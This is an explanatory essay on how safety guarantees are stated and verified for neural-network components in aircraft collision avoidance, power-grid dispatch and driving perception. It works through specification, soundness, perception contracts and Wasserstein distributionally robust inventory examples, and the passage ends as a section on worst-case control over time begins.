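# Verification and Worst-Case Safety Guarantees for Learned Components in Autonomous Systems

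## What a safety guarantee for a learned component says

A safety guarantee for an autonomous system is a claim, supported by a proof or by statistics, that the system will avoid a stated harm under stated conditions. Regulators already demand strong evidence of this kind for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. This evidence is harder to supply for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is typically a neural network that perceives, predicts or controls. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to them, and training sets the weights. Engineers don't write the resulting rule themselves, so they can't check it by reading it.

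Testing can only partly show that a learned component is safe. A network's inputs vary continuously, but tests check only finitely many of them, and a slight change to an input sometimes changes the output completely. Researchers are therefore interested in guarantees that cover a whole set of conditions, including the worst one.

### Learned components at work

Verification researchers often use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as an example. Its original logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks totaling under 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five advisories: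 clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this insufficient for a network, which could give a wrong advisory anywhere between the tested points.

On the road, learned components pick out other road users, predict their movements and help choose a path. Some failures there are breaches of a rule and not just poor driving. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, cite a Reuters report of December 2025 on a recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company, over a software issue that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. (A software issue need not lie in a learned component, but a guarantee for the car has to cover it either way.)

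Grid operators can use learned components to forecast demand and renewable output, detect anomalies and recommend corrective actions. Their standards are already written for the worst case. In an "N-1-1" study, planners remove one element of the network, allow the prescribed corrections, then remove another, and the grid must still work. In supply chains, the component forecasts demand or places the orders itself. The typical hazard is the bullwhip effect, in which delays turn modest changes in retail demand into large swings in orders further up the chain, even though each order looked sensible at the time.

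### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a guarantee in terms of a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to that model. When judging someone else's certificate, it helps to know what property it certifies, what conditions it covers, what model of the world it assumes, and how strong the guarantee is.

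In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) posed a safety question about the collision-avoidance networks that specifies all four parts of a guarantee. The property is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally once vertical separation is lost. The conditions are encounters that begin more than 60,760 feet apart, at any heading, with the system's own aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. In the world model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows each advisory immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The required strength is certainty, meaning that no path from any permitted start may end in a collision.

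Changing any of these changes the claim. For example, a proof that assumes intruders fly straight does not cover an intruder that turns.

The world model is probably the easiest part to overlook, because it can be introduced as a technical convenience. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. Nobody has a formula for every image such a camera might take, so they followed earlier researchers and replaced the camera with a second network, trained to produce a runway image of 8 by 16 grey pixels from the aircraft's position and heading. Their proofs apply to the real camera only to the extent that the generated images are faithful to it, which the proofs do not establish. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the world model to include every future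 effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much, which is a demanding standard for any system that relies on a camera.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts as "guaranteed safety by design" both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The second guarantee is weaker, and both differ from a claim about average performance.

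### Average, probable and worst

In a hypothetical case, a learned controller brakes a delivery vehicle for a stationary obstacle, and there are only two possible road conditions. On an ordinary road, the vehicle stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. On ice, it would need 20 metres more than it has, so its margin is −20 metres.

| Claim about the controller | Ice in 1 stop of 1,000 | Ice in 1 stop of 10 | Ice outside the operating domain |
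|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 4.975 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Probability of a collision | 0.1% | 10% | 0 |
| Worst margin | −20 m | −20 m | 5 m |

The collision barely affects the average. The probability reflects it, but changes a hundredfold in winter even though the controller is the same. The worst margin depends only on whether the set includes ice, not on how often ice occurs. Excluding ice from the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the vehicle may run, makes "never hits the obstacle" true, but someone then has to keep the vehicle off the ice.

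A middle position is to assume the worst distribution within a range of possible ones, called an ambiguity set. If the designer knows only that ice turns up in between 0.1% and 10% of stops, the designer should assume the worst mix in that range and state the risk as 10%. Dai and colleagues base much of their proposal on ambiguity sets.

Probabilistic claims often come from testing, and they depend on assumptions as much as on mileage. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" is about right, because if failures occur independently at a constant rate of one per million miles, the car still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes roughly three million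 failure-free miles. More miles do not help if driving conditions later change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier miles would no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

Statistical methods can also replace exhaustive proof. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts classical verification, which checks all possible behaviours of a system, with statistical verification, which checks a fraction 1 − δ of them, for a small δ that the engineer chooses. Statistical verification takes less effort and is often the only option, but it doesn't cover the remaining fraction δ, which may include dangerous conditions such as ice.

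Worst-case claims have their own weakness because they depend on the set of conditions the designer chooses to cover. Too small a set gives false reassurance, while too large a set leads to a system so cautious that it is of little use, or to no provable claim at all.

### Sound, complete, open loop, closed loop

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true (definitions adapted from *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some safe ones. The annual competition for network verifiers also favors soundness in its scoring. *The 7th International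 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers get 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample (a concrete input on which the property fails), get nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lose 150 points for a wrong answer.

A proof that a verification procedure is sound may not hold for the program that implements it. Katz and colleagues showed that their procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Because exact arithmetic was too slow, they ran the procedure in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and acknowledged that this version does not guarantee soundness.

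*Open loop* and *closed loop* describe what the property is about. An open-loop property concerns the network alone. Given a set *X* of inputs and a set *P* of forbidden outputs, the verifier must show that the network's output *f*(*x*) lies outside *P* for every *x* in *X*. For instance, Katz and colleagues proved for all 42 ACAS Xu networks they tried that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Because such a property needs no model of how aircraft fly, it is easier to prove than a closed-loop property but also narrower.

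In a closed loop, each action changes the next input. For example, the network commands a turn, the aircraft moves, and a second later the network receives a new geometry. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that the specification therefore applies to the states of the machine rather than the outputs of the network. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the formal specification consists of the possible starting states, the allowed disturbances, the equations of motion, the length and number of time steps, a goal region, and an unsafe region for each step. The system is safe if every trajectory reaches the goal and none enters an unsafe region at the corresponding step.

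A verifier usually tackles this by computing a set at least as large as the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can enter from the given starts. If even this enlarged set stays clear of the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period analysed. If the two overlap, the danger may be real or may come from the enlargement. (Control engineers also speak of an "open-loop controller", one that computes all its commands before operation begins. That is a different use of the phrase: ACAS Xu reacts to fresh inputs all the time, and one can still ask open-loop questions about its networks.)

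### Four routes and their origins

Engineers have four main ways to obtain a guarantee or something close to one. Minimax design chooses the decision or controller whose worst outcome over a stated set of conditions is least bad. Worst-case generation produces the inputs, scenarios or distributions that harm a given system most within stated limits. This reveals failures but doesn't prove that there are no others. Formal verification proves mathematically that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. Run-time enforcement checks each action the learned component proposes during operation and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

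The minimax idea comes from the theory of zero-sum games, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Robust control applied it to controllers, which must work for every plant within a stated range, and robust optimisation applied it to plans, which must stay feasible for every value the uncertain data might take. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski wrote two of the standard papers on robust optimisation, in 1998 and 2002.

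Network verification developed separately, from the formal checking of software and hardware. The earliest tools could handle networks of at most about 20 hidden nodes. Verification first reached networks that might be used in an aircraft in 2017, when Reluplex handled the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 nodes each. The competition for verification tools started in 2020, and its 2026 report lists thirteen tools. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

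### Assurance as a property of the deployment

Dai and colleagues want to combine these traditions under the name "assured autonomy". They work from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling under constraints, and start from what they call the autonomy paradox, that a system needs more formal structure as it receives more authority. Their architecture has three layers. A generative model produces scenarios that respect hard constraints, such as the conservation of stock or the capacity of a line. A stress-testing layer then searches an ambiguity set for the distribution of scenarios under which the chosen policy performs worst. An orchestration layer monitors the running system and specifies in advance who or what takes over when a signal crosses its threshold. In their supply-chain example, the system returns to a simple, conservative stocking rule when swings in upstream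 orders grow, and a human must authorise further orders if the trouble persists.

Their central claim is that assurance is "a closed-loop deployment property". It requires that, over time, actions stay feasible and robust to changed conditions and people can detect, audit and recover from failures. On this view, a good model is necessary, but it is not by itself evidence of safe operation.

*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. It gives the equations for the supply-chain example, a plant feeding a distribution centre, but does not solve them, and it mostly defers network verification and run-time safety filters to its research agenda. It is therefore better read as a specification of what an assured system would need than as evidence that the layers work together.

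Other work better supports the claim about the closed loop. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, states flatly that open-loop tools cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time. Bak and Tran, for example, analysed the ACAS Xu networks in the loop, under the generous assumptions listed above, and found encounters in which the aircraft collide. This is consistent with the earlier proofs, which concerned single outputs, because a collision results from a sequence of outputs. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran proved that a modified version of the system is safe. This version rounds the physical state (the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds) to a grid and computes the networks' inputs from the rounded values.

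A closed-loop proof is about a model of the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris whose developers formalised 20 requirements and checked them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Real aircraft likewise have noisy sensors and delayed responses, and other aircraft nearby turn. This leaves open what a certificate for the model implies about the system in use.

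## Turning a hazard into a property that can be checked

Safety engineers start from a loosely stated hazard, such as "the car hits someone on a crossing", but a verifier needs a precise statement about inputs and outputs. Translating the hazard into that statement takes several steps, and the proof will not reveal a mistake in any of them, because the verifier checks only the final formula.

### From the harm to the requirement

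AMLAS, from the University of York, is a documented procedure for turning hazards into properties that can be checked. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a learned component into six stages, and the first two produce the component's safety requirements.

Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole system, decide how much risk is acceptable (for example, by comparison with an existing system or from a standard), and work out which wrong outputs of the learned component could contribute to each hazard. They then allocate a requirement to the component. In the driving example that Hawkins and colleagues use, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement doesn't specify a network or a metric,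 but it depends on the rest of the system. If a conventional sensor also detects pedestrians, the requirement on the learned component can be less strict. The same may be true if a human supervises the system, although the allocation has to account for people's tendency to over-trust automation.

Engineers also have to state the operating domain, since a requirement without one would apply to every road in every weather. Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs can vary: differences among the people or objects the system meets, outside influences such as weather, and the known failure modes of the sensors. For a car that runs day and night, they list four lighting conditions: sunlight, cloud, rural roads under headlights and urban street lighting. Some variations are less obvious. For example, models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive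 to the hospital's admission criteria, which shift with demand and capacity, so a management decision can take such a model outside its operating domain.

The second stage rewrites the allocated requirement in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues then add requirements for performance and robustness. For performance, the detector must locate people to within 5 pixels of their true position and identify those in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For robustness, it must work throughout the stated range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

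An accuracy of 0.93 is an average, so it can't support a worst-case claim by itself. Misses in consecutive frames aren't independent, because a dark coat that hides someone in one frame is still there in the next. If 0.93 means that the detector misses 7% of people in any one frame, it will miss the same person in three consecutive frames more often than the one time in 2,900 that independence would imply. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, regardless of how much harm it does. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70.

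AMLAS covers only the component. Its safety argument assumes that the engineers allocated the right requirements to the component, and the justification for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A component can therefore pass every AMLAS stage even if its allocated requirements are wrong.

### A worked case: dispatching a power grid

Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem, which means choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet demand as cheaply as possible without breaking physical limits. A trained neural network can predict the solution directly from the demand, but its prediction may break those limits. The ml4acopf benchmark, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed for the verification competition, expresses this danger as a formula.

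AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023) uses as its example a test grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), 5 generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. The neural network receives 22 numbers, the active and reactive power demand at each load. Active power does the useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and helps hold up the voltage. The network uses these inputs to predict generator outputs and voltages. A second block of layers then calculates the line flows and how far each constraint is violated, giving the combined network 186 outputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers put this calculation inside the network because the competition's specification format had no sines or cosines.

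The specification has four families of constraints:

- **Power balance.** At each bus, generation minus demand equals the power leaving along the lines.
- **Thermal limits.** The flow on each line stays within the line's limits.
- **Generation bounds.** Each generator's active and reactive output stays within its range.
- **Voltage bounds.** The voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its range.

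A network that predicts real numbers will almost never balance a bus exactly, so the property needs a tolerance. Write *r*ᵢ for the imbalance in active power at bus *i*, and *p*ᵢ for the active demand there. AI4OPT's example requires

|*r*ᵢ| ≤ max(0.001, 0.01 × *p*ᵢ),

with the same rule for reactive power. A bus with a demand of 0.5 may be out of balance by 0.005, and one with a demand of 0.05 by 0.001, because the fixed minimum applies. On the scale usual for this test grid, where 1 means 100 megawatts, these are 0.5 and 0.1 megawatts.

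The set of inputs, *D*, is built around a reference demand for which a feasible solution exists. Each load may vary by up to *a*% in either direction, plus random noise of up to *b*%, where the user chooses *a* and *b*. The power-balance property requires the inequality to hold at every bus for every demand in *D*. A counterexample is a demand in *D* that puts at least one bus outside its tolerance.

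With many buses and lines, checking each constraint separately is slow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes extra layers that compute the exact worst violation across a set of constraints, so a verifier can check them all in one run. The layers use only the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The larger of two numbers *u* and *w* is *u* + ReLU(*w* − *u*), and repeating this step finds the largest of any number of violations. The property to check is that the largest excess over tolerance is never positive.

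A proof of all this would be useful to a grid operator, but it would establish less than "the dispatch is safe":

- The designers chose the size of the perturbation and the violation threshold by testing whether a simple attack, projected gradient descent, could easily find a failure. (The attack repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that makes the violation worse.) That is a sensible way to set a hard problem for verifiers. An operator would need to derive the tolerance from what the equipment can absorb.
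- Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. It may, for instance, include combinations of demand that never occur together.
- The only inputs are loads, so the proof would not cover a grid that has lost a line, let alone the two successive losses that an N-1-1 study examines.
- A real grid always balances. If the prediction leaves an imbalance, the actual flows will differ from the predicted ones, and a line that the prediction puts just under its thermal limit may really be over it.

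The last point makes the tolerance important, and networks of this kind can make large errors. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) used optimisation to search for inputs on which a different network, which predicts power flows on a 14-bus grid, disagrees most with the true solution. The errors reached 3.4 units in reactive power and 0.08 in voltage magnitude, where 1 is the nominal voltage. Operators commonly allow voltage to vary by only 0.05 or 0.06 either way. Moving a training input by as little as 0.04 units was enough to produce a prediction that was bad by Parker's criteria.

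### What different kinds of property would prove

The grid specification restricts a component's outputs for every input in a region. Verifiers also work with other kinds of property, and it helps to consider what useless component would satisfy each one.

| Kind of property | What it requires | A useless component that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every input within distance δ of *x* gets the same label as *x* | A classifier that gives every input the same label |
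| Global input–output rule | For every input in region *X*, the output lies in *Y* | One that obeys the rule in *X* and acts at random elsewhere |
| Monotonicity | Raising a given input never lowers the output | One with a constant output |
| Temporal rule | The system stays out of the unsafe region at every moment up to time *T* | A vehicle that never moves |

Local robustness is the easiest property to write down, because it needs only an example and a distance. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe two useful variants. Targeted robustness excludes one particular wrong label, so it can express the requirement that a 40 mph sign is never classified as 70 mph. Sensitivity changes one input feature at a time and shows which features the prediction depends on most. Grese and Pasareanu note that these guarantees cover only small regions around individual points.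 MetaRoom, a competition benchmark for indoor robots, includes camera movements of 0.00001 metres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which a moving robot would exceed almost at once. One way to get larger regions is to group training examples that share a label and verify a region around the centre of each group.

A global rule covers a whole class of situations, including ones that nobody sampled. The first standard ACAS Xu property listed in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* concerns an intruder that is at least about 55,948 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft (at most 60 feet per second against at least 1,145). In all such cases, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay on the correct side of a fixed threshold. This property doesn't determine which advisory the pilot or autopilot receives, because it limits only one of five scores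 and the system issues the advisory with the lowest.

Monotonicity is useful when engineers don't know the right answer but do know which way it should move when an input changes. Collins Aerospace contributed a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Its specifications include monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20% from a given reading, and "if-then" rules that require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the inputs fall within given ranges. A network whose estimates were always ten times too long could still satisfy monotonicity, but the range rules exclude such estimates wherever they apply.

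Temporal rules describe the hazard most directly, since accidents happen to systems over time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse in which an overhead robot must keep a minimum distance from a human worker throughout the task. It also describes a drone that inspects mines, where GPS does not work. If the drone loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land safely, so hovering until its battery dies would violate the rule. A temporal rule therefore often needs a "must eventually" part as well as a "must never" part. Both examples are closed-loop properties, so proving them requires a model of the robot and its surroundings.

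### The missing specification for perception

The grid network's inputs are the physical quantities that the requirement mentions. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixel arrays show a pedestrian. Engineers therefore can't formally state the requirement that the detector report a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend the output to mean and the explicit requirements. They think even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise in an open environment.

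In practice, human labels define what counts as correct, and only for the labelled images, so changing the labels changes the definition. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a retinal-image model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

Local robustness extends each image's label to the images very close to it. This is reasonable because a tiny change in brightness does not remove a pedestrian from a photograph. But a network can be robust and still wrong, if it misses the pedestrian in the original image and in all the nearby ones. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network provably classifies the image and all those nearby correctly. One image classifier in the 2026 competition classified 83.54% of its test images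 correctly, and 66.04% provably correctly under changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. Certified accuracy does not guarantee that the network will classify new photographs correctly, since they will almost never be that close to a test image.

One approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates images from the physical state, as in the taxiing example. The missing definition then becomes a question about the generator. Another approach is a *perception contract*, which bounds the error in the estimated state without specifying pixels. If *x* is the true state and *g*(*z*) is the network's estimate from image *z*, the contract requires |*g*(*z*) − *x*| ≤ ε for every image the camera could take in the operating domain. Engineers then prove that the controller is safe for every error within this bound.

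Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between a camera frame and the brakes taking hold. The car covers 10 metres in that half second and 40 while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the contract guarantees that the network never overstates the distance to a pedestrian by more than 3 metres, the car is safe as long as it brakes whenever the estimate is 53 metres or less. Understating the distance only makes the ride less comfortable, so the contract can allow larger errors in that direction. Missing the pedestrian altogether amounts to reporting an infinite distance, so it breaks the contract.

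The contract still has to hold for every possible image, and engineers usually have to support it by testing against surveyed positions. The overall guarantee is then a proof about the controller that depends on a statistical claim about the camera. I think this is an improvement over local robustness, because the bound is derived from the hazard and can be measured in metres.

Another option is to state the requirement for the whole system, for example that the car never enters a crossing while someone is on it. This requires no definition of a pedestrian in pixels, and testers can check the rule directly in a simulator or on a test track because they know where the pedestrians are. But a proof would still need a model of what the camera records, and a failure would not by itself show which component caused it. For this reason, AMLAS uses requirements for both the system and the component,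 and feeds new failure modes found in the component back into the system-level assessment.

### True proofs of the wrong property

Suppose someone proves the AMLAS-style requirement that the detector places each pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position, and installs the detector in the car above. The car's camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so the feet of a pedestrian *d* metres away appear 1,500/*d* pixels below the horizon. At 45 metres this is about 33 pixels. A permitted error of 5 pixels can reduce it to 28, which corresponds to an estimated distance of 53 metres. The car then starts to react at 45 metres when it needs to start at 50, and hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The proof is correct, but the property does not imply the 3-metre bound that the braking rule assumes, because an error of 5 pixels corresponds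 to a third of a metre at a distance of 10 metres and to 10 metres at a distance of 50.

Reviewers can catch such errors by asking what a bad component could do without breaking the rule. The bounding-box rule above limits only the boxes the detector draws, so a detector that draws none satisfies it. The accompanying requirements on presence and position rule out such a detector, which is a reason to review requirements as a set.

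Testing can catch errors that reviewers miss. Hawkins and colleagues recommend simulating a system that meets the component's requirements and checking whether it behaves safely. The simulated component should make the worst errors that the requirements allow, because an accurate one would not reveal the problem. In the example, a simulated component that always shifts the feet 5 pixels towards the horizon would produce the collision on the first run.

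Engineers can also violate the specification on purpose. They might cut one generator's predicted output by far more than the tolerance and confirm that the power-balance check fails. If it still passes, the formula may omit that bus, or the conditions on the inputs may contradict each other, which leaves no valid inputs and makes every property trivially true. The developers of the space-debris arm injected faults this way and found that their run-time monitors could detect them. The method tests only for faults that someone has thought of, so review is still needed.

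The checking software can also change the property. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints only within a numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, if one tool proved the original property and another refuted a relaxed version. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output falls short by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. That margin is a tenth of the smallest imbalance that AI4OPT's example allows at a bus.

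## Designing against the worst case in a stated set

Minimax design uses the stated set of conditions to choose a decision or controller, rather than to check a finished one. The same calculation gives the size of the worst outcome, which is the guarantee.

### From the average to the worst distribution

Most planning software, and most machine learning, minimises an average. Write θ for the decision, *z* for the uncertain condition it meets (a demand, a gust of wind, a sensor error) and ℓ(θ, *z*) for the resulting loss. If *z* follows a known probability distribution *P*, the problem is

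minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ, *z*)], with *z* drawn from *P*.

In practice nobody knows *P*, so planners average the loss over past observations. An optimiser that compares many decisions on one small sample tends to pick one that happens to do well on that sample, so the real loss is usually higher than the computed one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) discuss this effect, known as the "optimizer's curse", in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) warns that small changes in the data can also change the chosen decision a great deal.

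More data from the past doesn't help if conditions then change. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with a stock order. If each unsold unit costs *h* and each unit of unmet demand costs *b*, the best order is the *b*/(*b* + *h*) quantile of demand. For example, if *b* is nine times *h*, the planner should order enough to meet demand 90% of the time. But the quantile has to come from demand in the period the order covers, so a planner who takes it from last year's demand will order too little if demand has since risen.

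Robust optimisation, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, drops the probabilities. The planner states only a set *S* of possible conditions and solves

minimise over θ: the maximum of ℓ(θ, *z*) over all *z* in *S*.

Designing against the worst case in *S* gives a guarantee for every condition in *S*, but it ignores how often each condition occurs. Kuhn and colleagues say this can make the result too conservative for practical use.

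Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise. The planner states an ambiguity set 𝒬 of possible distributions and solves

minimise over θ: the maximum of E[ℓ(θ, *z*)] over all distributions *Q* in 𝒬, with *z* drawn from *Q*.

Herbert Scarf usually gets the credit for the idea, which he applied in 1958 to an inventory problem where only the mean and variance of demand were known. The guarantee now concerns the worst average that any distribution in the set can produce.

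### Which distributions belong in the set

Suppose a warehouse has recorded four demands, 80, 100, 110 and 130 units, and treats them as equally likely. Demand can't exceed 160 units. The loss is the shortfall, the demand that the stock doesn't cover. With a stock of 120, only the demand of 130 causes a shortfall, so the expected shortfall is 10/4 = 2.5 units. With a stock of 140, it is zero. If the four records represent future demand poorly, the expected shortfall could be higher, and how much higher depends on the kind of ambiguity set.

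A *moment set* contains every distribution that has a given mean and variance, or that meets some similar condition. The four demands have a mean of 105 and a variance of 325. The set with those moments includes a distribution in which demand is about 97 in 82% of periods and about 143 in the other 18%. Under that distribution, a stock of 120 has an expected shortfall of 4.2, the largest for any distribution in the set. Moment sets need little data and are often easy to optimise over. But, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes some that ample data would rule out. For example, ten years of varied records would rule out a demand with only two possible values.

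A *divergence set* contains the distributions close to the recorded one, as measured by a formula that compares their probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, is the sum of *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the recorded probability of demand *i* and *q*ᵢ is its probability under the alternative. If the alternative gives any weight to a demand missing from the records, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The set therefore contains only reweightings of the four recorded demands. A stock of 140 has no shortfall under any of these distributions, however large the set, because none of them includes a demand above 130. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler set around the recorded data cannot contain it.

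A *Wasserstein set* avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand along the demand axis. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the least total work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance:

W(*P*, *Q*) = the minimum, over all transport plans Π from *P* to *Q*, of the average of |*z* − *z*′| under Π.

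The ambiguity set is a ball containing every distribution within a radius *r* of the recorded one. With *r* = 5, moving the entire quarter of probability at 130 up to 150 gives a distribution exactly on the edge of the ball, since ¼ × 20 = 5. Unlike a divergence set, the ball includes distributions that put probability on unrecorded demands, and they can put more on demands near the recorded ones than on distant ones.

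### Finding the worst distribution

The worst distribution in the ball depends on the decision:

| Demand | 80 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 160 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 with a stock of 120; 0 with 140 |
| Worst for a stock of 120 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Worst for a stock of 140 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/6 | 3.3 |

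With a stock of 120, a demand of 130 already exceeds the stock, so each further unit of demand adds a unit of shortfall. Moving the whole quarter of the probability from 130 to 150 therefore adds 5 to the expected shortfall. With a stock of 140, the first 10 units of any increase from 130 cause no shortfall, so moving less probability further does more damage. Moving one sixth all the way to 160 gives the same product of probability and distance (1/6 × 30 = 5) and causes a shortfall of 20 there, which makes the expected shortfall about 3.3. Moving the whole quarter to 150 would produce an expected shortfall of only 2.5.

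The table shows that the shortfall can reach 7.5 and 3.3, but not that it can't be higher. Checking every distribution in the ball is impossible, because there are infinitely many. The dual form of the problem removes this difficulty. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, under mild conditions, the worst expected loss over the ball equals

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λ*r* + (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxᵤ [ℓ(*u*) − λ|*u* − *z*ᵢ|],

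where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the *N* records and *u* ranges over the possible demands. One can read λ as a price on transport. For each record, an imagined adversary looks for the demand that does the most harm after paying λ for every unit of distance. The search over distributions thus becomes a search for one number, λ, plus a small separate problem for each record.

Any value of λ gives a valid upper bound, so the two results are easy to check. For a stock of 120 and λ = 1, the gain from moving the record of 130 upwards equals the penalty, so its term stays at 10, and moving the other three gives no net gain. The bound is 1 × 5 + 10/4 = 7.5, which matches the table and is therefore the exact worst case. For a stock of 140 and λ = 2/3, moving the record of 130 to 160 gives a gain of 20 and a penalty of 20. All four terms are zero, and the bound is 2/3 × 5, or about 3.3.

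Without the limit of 160 on demand, moving ever smaller amounts of probability to ever larger demands would bring the expected shortfall with a stock of 140 arbitrarily close to 5, though no distribution would reach it. Every other stock level would also have a worst case exactly 5 above its recorded average. The radius would then raise the reported risk without changing which stock level is best, so the robust calculation would give a planner no guidance.

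The dual form is widely available. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves it in a very general setting, and when the loss consists of straight-line pieces, as the shortfall does, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the whole problem to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The catch is the inner maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) notes that the reduction to a single number helps only if one can compute it. When the loss depends on the output of a neural network, the inner problem can have many local maxima, and a search that stops at one of them underestimates the worst case. The resulting figure is then no longer an upper bound. (Methods that train a second network to sample from the worst distribution, such as that of Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in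 *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, are better suited to stress testing.)

### The worst case as a game over time

The warehouse makes one decision and then learns the demand. A vehicle acts continually, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

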